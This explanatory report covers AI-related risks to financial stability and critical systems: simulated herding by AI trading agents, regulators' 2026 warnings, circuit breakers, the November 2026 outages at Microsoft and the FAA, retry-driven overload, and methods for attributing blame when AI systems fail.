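The researchers trained the agents for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times. The agents coordinated almost perfectly, withdrawing together when θ was below about 0.56 and staying in together when it was higher.

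The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return was the same as before. An investor who cared only about the average return would have behaved as before, but the Q-learning agents now withdrew whenever θ was below about 0.85, even at values where staying was the better choice whatever the others did.

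Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent has learned that staying is worth 1.6. Five defaults in a row would cut that estimate to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The chance that any given five rounds are all defaults is 1 in 3,125, but over 500,000 rounds such runs are bound to occur. The agent then withdraws and seldom discovers that staying usually pays, because it tries actions at random less often as training goes on. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on any stove again. The agent's withdrawals also reduce the payoff for the agents that stay.

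The size of the rare loss strongly affected whether the agents stayed. When investors in a failed fund got back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the agents began staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. A lower learning rate delayed the drift towards withdrawal but did not remove its cause.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the Q-learning agents with 30 runs of DeepSeek's R1, a language model. They gave each run the same instructions and set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Adding the risk of default barely changed the model's decisions, because it compared average payoffs. It also correctly calculated how many withdrawals would make staying a mistake.

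But when both outcomes were possible, the runs differed in their predictions of what the other investors would do. Runs that predicted the others would stay also stayed. Runs that predicted withdrawals, treated both actions as equally likely, or guarded against the worst case withdrew. The fund therefore lost some but not all of its investors, and the number was hard to predict.

The guesses converged when each run received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. In one test with θ at 0.55, all 30 assumed that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Sixteen withdrew and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. Fewer runs withdrew when the researchers' instructions described the same choice without mentioning a fund.

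The 30 runs of one model did not all act the same way, so a shared model does not guarantee herding. The Q-learning agents did herd, even though each learned separately, because they used the same method and had similar experiences. A supervisor would therefore need to know what kind of AI a fund uses, how the developer trained it and what information it receives. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on the first two.

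The numbers would not carry over to a real fund. The study used one language model and a basic form of Q-learning, and never put both in the same market. The hot stove effect also depends on agents experimenting less over time. The researchers defend this assumption by arguing that experimenting costs money, but a firm could train its software on past crashes instead of letting it learn only from its own losses.

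### How AI could steady a market

AI could also make markets more stable. In *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian (2026) expects AI trading in normal conditions to lower costs, make it easier to find a buyer or seller, and make prices reflect new information faster. He adds that well-governed AI could reduce human biases and make investors' decisions more varied. In the example of forced selling, a model that detected an excessive price fall and bought would lower k and might stop the loop.

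*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested part of this case by replacing the algorithmic traders in a simulated market with language-model agents of varying ability. The agents could make the market more stable, but this benefit disappeared when they all had the same information. If that information was misleading, the market could become less stable than one with only uninformed traders. The agents' behaviour also became more correlated as the models became more capable, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more of their errors.

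Both simulations suggest that firms could reduce herding by giving their models different information, even if they bought the models from the same developer. That would be hard, since traders all want the same company results and economic news as soon as they appear. The benefits seen in normal conditions also may not hold in a crisis, when a fund whose model recommends buying may have no money left to buy with.

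### What financial authorities warned of in 2026

Authorities wrote about three different dangers. In herding, every firm's AI may work as its owner intended, and the harm comes from the firms' combined trades. In a cyberattack, an intruder steals data or disables systems. Dependence on a shared supplier can cause harm if the supplier's service fails, even without an attack or a trade.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) puts cyber risk first. It describes AI that finds and exploits software weaknesses on a larger scale and could disrupt several financial firms at once. It calls other routes to instability, including AI trading, "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative". Trading firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, coding help and other lower-risk work. The Bank expects correlated behaviour could become more likely if firms let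 these systems make trading decisions.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, also concentrated on attacks in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), issued on 25 June. According to the ESRB's press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. Its scientific committee had taken a broader view in 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), the committee named five features of AI that could amplify systemic risk, including the uniformity of models, their speed and excessive reliance on them.

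Adrian, who heads the IMF's work on capital markets, wrote in July that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional ones. He warned that future flash crashes may come more from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information than from coding errors. He also called on central banks to map which firms depend on the same cloud, data and model suppliers.

In August, Andrew Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. According to the FSB's summary (FSB, 2026), his most immediate concern was the effect of advanced AI on cyber risk, and he asked for more resilience at critical technology suppliers. He also warned that borrowing, high share prices and optimism about AI could amplify a market fall. That warning is about the prices investors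 pay for AI companies, and it would apply even if people, rather than AI, made every trade.

The evidence is stronger for growing dependence on suppliers than for herding by AI. *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* cites 2024 figures showing that the three largest outside providers supplied 44 per cent of the third-party AI models at UK financial firms, up from 18 per cent in 2022. On herding, authorities have good evidence about forced selling but little about AI's part in it. The Bank of England found that hedge funds had amplified swings in UK government bond yields in 2026 by reducing their borrowing, and that their borrowing in share markets had risen significantly. It did not attribute either development to similar AI models. None of these authorities identified a crash caused by herding among modern AI systems.

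Central banks are trying to find out how likely an AI-driven sell-off is. The Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to observe language models that manage portfolios in a simulated market, according to its *Project Logos* (2026). The Bank of England is also testing for herding that could deepen a sell-off, Reuters reported in April in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Such simulations can compare AI designs under the same conditions, but their results will depend on how well the researchers guess what real firms will build.

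### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices move too far or too fast. In the US, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent pauses it again, and one of 20 per cent closes it for the day. The pauses at 7 and 13 per cent don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares. The market-wide thresholds were higher during the Flash Crash, and prices never reached them. The five-second pause in E-Minis came instead from the exchange's own safeguard.

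A pause in trading gives people time to check whether the news is real and buyers time to arrive. In the example of forced selling, enough new buyers could reduce the loop's factor from 1.2 to 0.5, so that each later fall is smaller than the one before. But the funds still owe their loans, and if no buyers come, they still have to sell when trading resumes.

In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for research, along with whether designers could build public policy goals into AI agents' objectives.

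A market-wide rule would avoid one problem seen in the Flash Crash, when firms that switched off their own systems left the others with fewer buyers. But a switch that stopped only AI agents would require a reliable way to identify their orders, and it would also stop any agents that were buying. A circuit breaker that responds to prices can operate without identifying which orders come from AI. Anand and colleagues favour safeguards like this, which work whatever type of AI firms use.

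Any known threshold can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 4 January, its first day in use, the market reopened after the pause and fell to the 7 per cent threshold within minutes. The same happened on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the rule that day.

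These events are consistent with a rush to sell, but investors were also worried about China's currency and economy, so some of the selling would have happened anyway. More systematic evidence is mixed. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues found that the prices of individual shares in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one, which matters more in a crash. US markets hit the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, although some of its members ran the system they were judging.

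The gap between thresholds may explain part of the difference. In China, only 2 percentage points separated a short pause from closure for the day, so traders had good reason to sell as soon as the market reopened. In the US, 6 points separate the first pause from the second, and another 7 separate the second from closure for the day.

AI agents could react more uniformly than people do to a threshold that triggers a trading halt. The language models in the fund simulation disagreed because they had no information about what the others would do, and a published threshold might lead them to expect the same thing. Anand and colleagues did not include halts in their simulation, but a central bank could add one and compare the agents' sales just before the threshold with their sales at the same prices without a halt.

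## Tight coupling, lost safety margins and the outages of November 2026

A trading halt gives people time to find out why prices are falling. Many computer systems have no such pause. They are tightly coupled, meaning their parts depend on one another with so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. During one week in November 2026, systems failed at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines, and in US air traffic control. Officials and engineers disagreed about whether AI had played a part.

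### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a misleading indicator light led the operators to believe it had closed, so they reduced the flow of water the reactor needed. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some accidents of this kind are a normal result of a system's design, even if they are rare.

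His theory depends on two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Coupling is tight when a process leaves little time or room to correct a fault. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling, so faults can combine in unexpected ways and do harm before anyone understands them.

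Testing cannot cover every combination of faults. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and about 3.9 million groups of four. An engineer who tested one group of four every hour would need 447 years to test them all. Extra safety devices help against known faults, but Perrow pointed out that they also add parts that can interact.

Perrow also thought that the two properties make conflicting demands on management, because complex interactions call for staff who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central rules. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with research on what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did dangerous work with very few accidents. Staff there trained constantly and reported small errors. They followed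 the hierarchy in quiet periods, but at busy moments the person who knew most could take charge, whatever their rank.

This is a good answer to the claim that no organisation can meet both demands, but it doesn't show that ordinary firms will pay for such training. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of near-accidents with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

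Perrow's theory is also hard to test, which is a more basic objection. He placed industries on his chart by his own judgement and acknowledged having no reliable way to measure either property. If a tightly coupled system runs safely for decades, a supporter can say that its accident has not happened yet. Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory applies to very few accidents. Poor management can explain even some of Perrow's own examples. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve similar to the one that failed there had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the reactor's manufacturer had not passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island's operators.

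The theory therefore predicts little about when a system will fail, but it gives institutions a reason to look at how quickly their AI acts. A clerk can catch a mistake in a letter that an AI drafted the day before, but when an agent changes a thousand records at once, staff can only fix its mistakes afterwards.

### How safety margins disappear

In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort pushes organisations towards the limit of safe operation. Each small saving usually does no harm, so managers have little reason to stop.

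A standard formula for queues shows why the loss is easy to miss. If a server can answer C requests a second and D arrive at random times, the average time to an answer is

1/(C − D) seconds

When capacity C is 100 requests per second, the average response time is 0.05 seconds if 80 requests arrive each second and 0.2 seconds if 95 arrive. Few users would notice the difference. But at 80 requests per second the service can lose almost a fifth of its capacity and still keep up, while at 95 it can lose less than a twentieth.

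### Why an overloaded service stays down

Suppose a service with capacity for 100 requests a second normally receives 80. When a request fails, the user's software tries again, up to two more times. A fault then stops the service for a minute. Every request fails three times, and the load rises to

80 × 3 = 240 requests a second

Engineers fix the fault, but the service now receives more than twice the load it can handle. It would still recover if it gave 100 useful answers a second, because that exceeds the 80 new requests arriving each second and the retries would gradually stop. But an overloaded server usually gives fewer, because it divides its time among so many requests that many answers arrive after the user's software has stopped waiting.

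If a share f of all attempts fails, the load is

80 × (1 + f + f²)

If only 20 answers a second arrive in time, the load settles at about 219 attempts a second, 91 per cent of which fail. Retries alone now keep the service overloaded, even if the original fault is gone. In this example, the service stays down if it gives fewer than about 79 useful answers a second while overloaded.

Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). To end it, engineers usually have to reduce the load. If they admit only 33 new requests a second, the load stays below 100 even when every request needs three attempts. They can then admit more as answers begin to arrive in time. Capping retries at 10 per cent of new requests would prevent the problem, because the load could never exceed 88.

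Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose a hospital's AI agent calls a ranking product, which calls a model provider's gateway, which calls the model. If the agent, the product and the gateway each try three times, one request can reach the model 27 times.

### Microsoft's Exchange Online

On 12 November, users around the world began to lose access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reported that Microsoft blamed two separate bugs. The company's final account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) of 20 November, instead describes one hidden defect and three operating conditions that exposed it. The failure developed as follows:

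1. In July, Microsoft installed a software fix on its gateway servers, through which users connect to Exchange. The fix contained the defect but caused no visible trouble for more than three months.
2. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same gateway.
3. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Microsoft first attributed this to an unrelated issue and later to planned maintenance.
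4. North American traffic reached its daily peak. Under this load, the defect made processes on a server wait for one another until the server stopped responding.
5. Microsoft's software sent the traffic to servers that still worked, and many of those failed too.

More than 80 per cent of the gateway servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies that figure only to North America. If four fifths of a group of servers fail and the traffic stays the same, each remaining server receives five times its normal load. This resembles Motter and Lai's model of overload, except that the servers also shared a defect. A separate fault disabled the barriers between regions that should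 have contained the failure.

Engineers took about three hours to establish that missing servers, not a surge in total traffic, were causing the overload. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again when engineers restarted them. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from the network-monitoring company Kentik, found that retries by users' software also delayed recovery. Microsoft recorded the disruption as over after 23 hours and 50 minutes, but a surge of requests then overloaded a service that monitors meeting-room equipment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?*.

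Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations and used paper records, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The outage also disrupted courts in several countries, and tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to Microsoft email returned errors. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion, though any estimate depends on how much of the delayed work people later completed.

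The outage fits Perrow's theory because ordinary conditions combined with a hidden defect and the failure spread automatically. It also gives Hopkins's side some support, because a test on current hardware with realistic traffic might have found the defect. Microsoft had load-tested the July fix only on older servers with fewer processor cores, although newer servers were more susceptible.

### The ground stop and the failures that followed

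On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped almost all departures in the US. A newly installed network device in El Dorado, Arkansas, had begun to flood the agency's telecommunications network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which overloaded older equipment. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude flights reported unreliable radar and communications, at times on both their main and backup lines. According to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*, a device installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

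The FAA ordered the ground stop at 3:54 p.m. Eastern Time, 18 minutes after the first problems, and lifted it at 8:15 p.m. IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday* gives 9,132 cancellations for Friday and another 3,374 by early Saturday, or about 12,500 in total, including cancellations with other causes. Flights could not return to normal immediately because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities and many crew members had reached their legal limits on working hours.

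The companies involved disagree about the cause. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), whose subsidiary made the new device, had said the week before that the device was not a router and had worked as L3Harris configured it. AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* reported that HPE's chief executive said L3Harris had left on a feature the device did not need. L3Harris describes two working devices interacting badly, as Perrow's theory would predict, while HPE describes a more ordinary configuration mistake.

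Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed old equipment and nearly doubled his funding request to Congress, to $50 billion. He had an interest in that explanation, but the concern about old equipment has independent support. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable.

The Berkeley group used air traffic control as one of its examples of high reliability, and the ground stop supports part of its case. The network failed, but the FAA put safety first and stopped departures before the unreliable signals could cause a collision.

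The other two failures were smaller, and their causes are less clear. On 16 November, some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using the bank's services. The bank blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions involving other banks. Later that day, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use. The fault lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights. United described it only as a technology problem.

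### Whether AI played a part

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and said that companies were patching software flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models had found thousands of flaws within a few months. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could also be contributing.

More patches could plausibly cause more outages. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one, a company that installs 100 a month should expect an outage about every ten months. At 500 a month, it should expect one every two months. If staff also spend less time testing each patch, the risk rises further.

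But the published causes give this explanation little support. The FAA's trouble began with a replacement of old wiring. Microsoft's defect did arrive in a fix, but the company released that fix in stages over several weeks, which does not suggest an emergency patch. El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause. Its denial warrants some caution because it sells such tools, but no public evidence contradicts it. Chase and United have published too little to settle the question for their systems. The FAA had also begun to introduce an AI tool for managing traffic. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that the tool's maker denied any link to the ground stop. L3Harris and HPE both place the fault elsewhere.

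Walker (2026) interviewed engineers for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and they were mostly sceptical that the outages had a shared cause. Liz Fong-Jones, of the software company Honeycomb, said that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures had been happening for decades. David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, said that organisations were removing tests and safeguards to run complex systems faster and more cheaply, a broader criticism that does not depend on AI.

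Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the US in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But over 30 days it counted only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Reports can rise while outages fall because one failure at a service as large as Microsoft's can produce a great many reports.

Even unrelated outages will sometimes cluster. If five major outages occur in a typical 30 days, independently and at a steady rate, about one week in nine will contain three or more, and about a quarter of 30-day periods will contain three or fewer. The counts therefore cannot show that AI has made outages either more or less common. A better test would compare how many outages followed security patches before AI sped up the search for flaws with how many have followed them since. The records needed for this may not exist for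 US aviation. Skores (2025) reported in *IT outages are plaguing air travel. Here’s what to know* that nobody collects data on technology outages across the national system.

The week contained several patterns of failure:

| Event | Pattern | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's gateway servers failed in succession | Common cause and cascade | They shared a defect, and each failure moved traffic to other servers |
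| Hospitals, courts and companies lost email together | Common cause | They all depended on Exchange Online |
| Air traffic centres lost reliable signals | Cascade, then common cause | A flood of messages overloaded a network that the centres shared |
| Airlines cancelled more flights on Saturday | Cascade | Friday's stop had left aircraft and crews in the wrong places |
| Microsoft, the FAA, Chase and United failed in one week | Probably coincidence | No published cause connects them |

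None of these failures began in an AI model, so they are weak evidence about how often shared AI fails. They are better evidence about the gateways, networks and email that an institution's AI agent also needs. The agent would have stopped working when they did.

### Slack and separation

Spare capacity helps a system absorb a fault, but it is expensive because the equipment is idle most of the time. In the retry example, a service would need capacity for 240 requests a second, three times its normal load, to survive every possible retry. Limiting retries would cost far less than adding that capacity.

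Separate pools of servers can stop one service from overloading another. According to IT之家's *微软公布 Outlook 全球宕机最终报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Microsoft's final report on the global Outlook outage, Microsoft plans to divide its gateway capacity into such pools by early 2027. By the end of 2026, it also plans to keep rerouted Teams traffic within the affected region.

Separate pools need more servers in total because they cannot share spare capacity. Suppose email needs 60 servers at its peak and chat needs 40, each needs half as many at other times, and the peaks never coincide. A shared pool would need 80 servers, while separate pools would need 100 in total.

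Spare equipment helps only if it works when needed. In September 2025, a communications failure stopped flights at Dallas's two main airports for about five hours. CBS News reported in *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* that the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure the backups worked. In October 2026, a power cut at a Google data centre in London disrupted banks and hospitals. Haranas (2026) reported in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* that a misconfigured controller had contributed to the failure.

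Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) concludes that similar outages should not happen again if Microsoft completes its planned repairs. That seems too confident, because the barriers between regions were also a safeguard and they failed during the outage.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company gives a change to a few users first and waits before giving it to more. This works well for faults that appear quickly. Microsoft's July fix passed a staged rollout because the conditions that exposed its defect did not occur together until November.

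Suppose the conditions that trigger a defect occur in 6 per cent of weeks. A four-week trial would have only a 22 per cent chance of exposing it, and a 90 per cent chance would require a 38-week trial. If the update were a security patch, attackers would have those 38 weeks to exploit the flaw it fixes. Testing under deliberately difficult conditions is faster, and Microsoft now plans to load-test its newest servers with more realistic traffic.

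A long record of success can also mislead. Technicians had installed the FAA's new type of device at least 68 times without trouble. But if each installation had a 4 per cent chance of causing a serious fault, 68 in a row would still succeed about 6 per cent of the time.

Hospitals would face the same limit if they tried a new AI model at two sites first. With 100 emergency patients a day at each site, a week's trial covers 1,400 people. If the model is wrong about one patient in 1,000, there is a 25 per cent chance that the trial will include no errors, and staff might not recognise an error that did occur.

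The rollout system can itself be faulty. In 2020, a defect in Microsoft's system sent an update to all five groups of users at once instead of starting with a test group. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reported that the same defect disabled automatic reversal of the update, so engineers had to undo it by hand.

### Manual fallback and restoration

When British hospitals turned to paper in November, they could continue some of their work, but more slowly. A fallback that handles only part of the demand creates a backlog. If a hospital normally ranks 100 patients a day with AI and staff can rank only 60 by hand, the backlog grows by 40 people a day. The hospital must also pay for staff and their regular practice, especially if reliance on AI has weakened their skills.

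A fallback should not depend on the service it replaces. During the Microsoft outage, British police chiefs told people with urgent concerns to telephone, which worked because the telephone network did not run through Exchange. A hospital that stores its paper forms and emergency contacts only in its email system would lose access to them when email failed.

Some systems can stop safely while engineers repair them, as air traffic control did by keeping aircraft on the ground. Hospitals have a stronger reason than most institutions to pay for a manual alternative, because emergency care cannot stop safely.

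Organisations also need to know how to restart a system that has stopped completely. Electricity companies call this a black start and keep some power stations that can start without power from the grid. Computer companies can face a similar problem. In October 2021, a network failure at Facebook also disabled tools its engineers needed to repair the network.

Microsoft's engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the repair, restart it again and return it to use. Their normal tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was months old. Engineers also have to restart servers in a controlled order, because a server that returns alone may receive the traffic of all the others.

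A hospital that wants to go back to an earlier AI model may also find that its provider has withdrawn it. The hospital's contract could require the provider to keep the old version available for a fixed period, and staff could practise switching back during a quiet shift. The provider would then have to maintain two versions, and the practice would take staff away from other work. If an AI agent had already changed patients' records, restoring the old model would not correct them. Staff would need a separate log of the agent's actions to find and reverse the errors.

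## Why the cause of a failure is hard to identify

A log of an AI agent's actions can help staff reverse its errors, but it may not be enough to establish what caused them. After the ground stop of November 2026, L3Harris and HPE gave conflicting explanations of the same network device. Investigators often lack evidence, but they can disagree even when the evidence is complete, because the usual tests for a cause give odd results when several things go wrong together.

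### The but-for test

The most common test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a particular event. Suppose a bank loses £100 million because its AI provider released a faulty update and the bank's staff skipped a review that would have caught it. Both mistakes were necessary for the loss, so preventing either one would have saved the bank £100 million. The two effects add up to £200 million, twice what the bank lost.

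Now suppose the model provider and the software company that builds on its model both released faulty updates on the same night, and either update alone would have caused the whole loss. Neither update counts as a cause under the test, because each firm can truthfully say that the bank would have lost the money without its update.

The answer also depends on what the bank would have done instead. If its previous AI model would have lost £30 million that night, the update cost £70 million compared with keeping the old model, and £100 million compared with manual work that would have lost nothing.

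### Actual causes

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation in 2005 that handles such cases. Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the simpler version, one or more events caused a harm if they meet three conditions:

1. The events and the harm both happened.
2. The harm would not have happened if the events had been different and certain other facts had stayed as they were. The investigator may choose which facts to hold fixed, or hold none fixed.
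3. No smaller group of these events meets the second condition.

When there are two faulty updates, neither meets the second condition alone. Together they do, because the bank would have lost nothing if neither update had been made. The pair is therefore the cause, and each update is part of that cause.

Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility in 2004. For the simpler definition, it is

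1/(number of events in the cause + number of facts held fixed)

Each of the two updates gets a degree of 1/2. If three updates had each been enough, each would get 1/3. In the first example, the faulty update and the skipped review are each a cause on their own, so each gets 1. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they measure how close each event came to making the difference, not its share of the loss.

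Holding facts fixed matters when one fault causes a failure that another fault would otherwise have caused. Suppose a power cut stops a bank's payment server at 1 p.m., and a faulty update would have crashed the server at 2 p.m. if it had still been running. At 3 p.m. customers cannot pay. They could not have paid even without the power cut, so the power cut is not a cause under the but-for test. Under Halpern's definition, the investigator can hold fixed the fact that the update never crashed the server. With that fact fixed, the server would have been working at 3 p.m. without the power cut, so the power cut is a cause and the update is not.

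This result depends on how the investigator describes the event. A description that includes only the power cut, the update and the failed payments leaves out whether the update crashed the server. The two faults then look interchangeable, and each gets 1/2. The definition also requires the investigator to know what would have happened in situations that never occurred, which is hard to establish for an AI model.

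### Dividing a loss with the Shapley value

Insurers and courts may need to divide a loss among its causes so that the shares add up to the whole. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, is one way to do this. Each cause's share is the amount it adds to the loss when the causes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

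If the £100 million loss requires both a faulty update and a skipped review, the first one counted adds nothing and the second adds £100 million. Each is counted second in half of the possible orders, so each is assigned £50 million of the loss. If either of two updates is enough to cause the loss, the first one counted adds £100 million and the second adds nothing, so each is again assigned £50 million.

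| | Saved by removing one cause | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss needs both causes | £100 million | 1 | £50 million |
| Either cause is enough | Nothing | 1/2 | £50 million |

Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a loss among its causes has these four properties: the shares add up to the total loss, causes with identical effects get equal shares, a cause that never changes the loss gets nothing, and a cause's share of two losses combined is the sum of its shares of each. In both examples the causes have identical effects, so the second property requires an equal split. An investigator who reports a 50–50 split has applied this rule rather than measured each cause's share. Another reasonable rule, equally consistent with the facts, might put the whole loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

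The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the causes. Suppose the faulty update combined a code change by one team with a settings change by another, and the loss required both changes and the skipped review. If the investigator counts three causes instead of two, each gets £33.3 million, and the share for the skipped review falls by a third although the events are the same. The Shapley value is still useful when the parties agree in advance how to count causes, because it gives them a predictable way to settle.

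### Obstacles in practice

All these methods assume that investigators can find out what would have happened otherwise. With AI this is often difficult, for five reasons.

The cause of a failure is hard to identify partly because a model's output can vary between runs. If a model makes a particular mistake in 10 per cent of runs, one correct answer after a repair is little evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired model would have been right nine times out of ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a repair halves the error rate, engineers would need about 435 runs with it and 435 without it. Output can vary even when a model is set to choose its most likely answer. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a proposal for tracing failures among AI agents, note that a server handling several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding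 and sometimes the answer. They could repeat results exactly only by fixing the model and its settings and running requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

Providers also change their models, sometimes without telling the institutions that use them. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers had fallen from 84 to 51 per cent. A hospital that investigates a mistake by repeating last month's request may therefore be testing a different model from the one that made it.

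Logs may be incomplete because engineers usually keep them to fix bugs, not to settle disputes. Du and Chen point out that nobody can use such a log to prove who made each entry, that the entries are in the right order, or that none are missing. They add that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, but this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

Even good records may be spread among several organizations. In the case of the forty hospitals, each hospital knows how long its patients waited, the software company knows the instructions it sent to the model, the provider knows which version answered, and the cloud company knows whether a server was overloaded. If each of the four had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping usable records, all four sets would exist only 41 per cent of the time. Each organization also has a reason to withhold records that could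 count against it.

Finally, some harm is visible only when data from many institutions are combined. Suppose the old version of the model misranked 2 patients in 1,000 and the new one misranks 3. A hospital that ranks 100 patients a day would expect 9 errors a month instead of 6. Even with the old version, it would see 9 or more in about 15 per cent of months, so the change would be easy to miss. Across forty hospitals, the expected number rises from 240 to 360 a month, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

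The pooled figures show that the new version did harm, but not which patients it harmed. If the hospitals had kept what they sent to the model and the provider had kept the old version, they could rerun all 360 cases on the old version and see which ones it ranked correctly. If either were missing, nobody could tell the patients harmed by the update from those the old version would also have ranked wrongly.

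### Asking AI to find the mistake

When a group of AI agents fails at a task, a developer may have to read a long record of their messages to find out why. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. They built a benchmark, Who&When, from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required steps such as searching the web. Software had assembled all but one of the systems, Magentic-One, which experts had designed.

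Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each of 184 failures. They looked for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the first labels. They then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed.

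The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find the mistake that caused a failure. They gave it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or asked it repeatedly which half of the remaining record contained the mistake. At best, the model identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. On the longer records from Magentic-One, no method found the right step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

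Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for short records, which average 9 steps, and long ones, which average 29.

| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model | 30% | 13% | 46% | 0% |
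| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Judging by the percentages, the researchers tested only 63 short records and 28 long ones, so small differences between the leading models mean little. Models have improved since 2025, but the best still get the step wrong roughly half the time on short records and more often on long ones. A developer could use such a model to decide where to look first, but it is not accurate enough for an insurer to use in deciding who pays.

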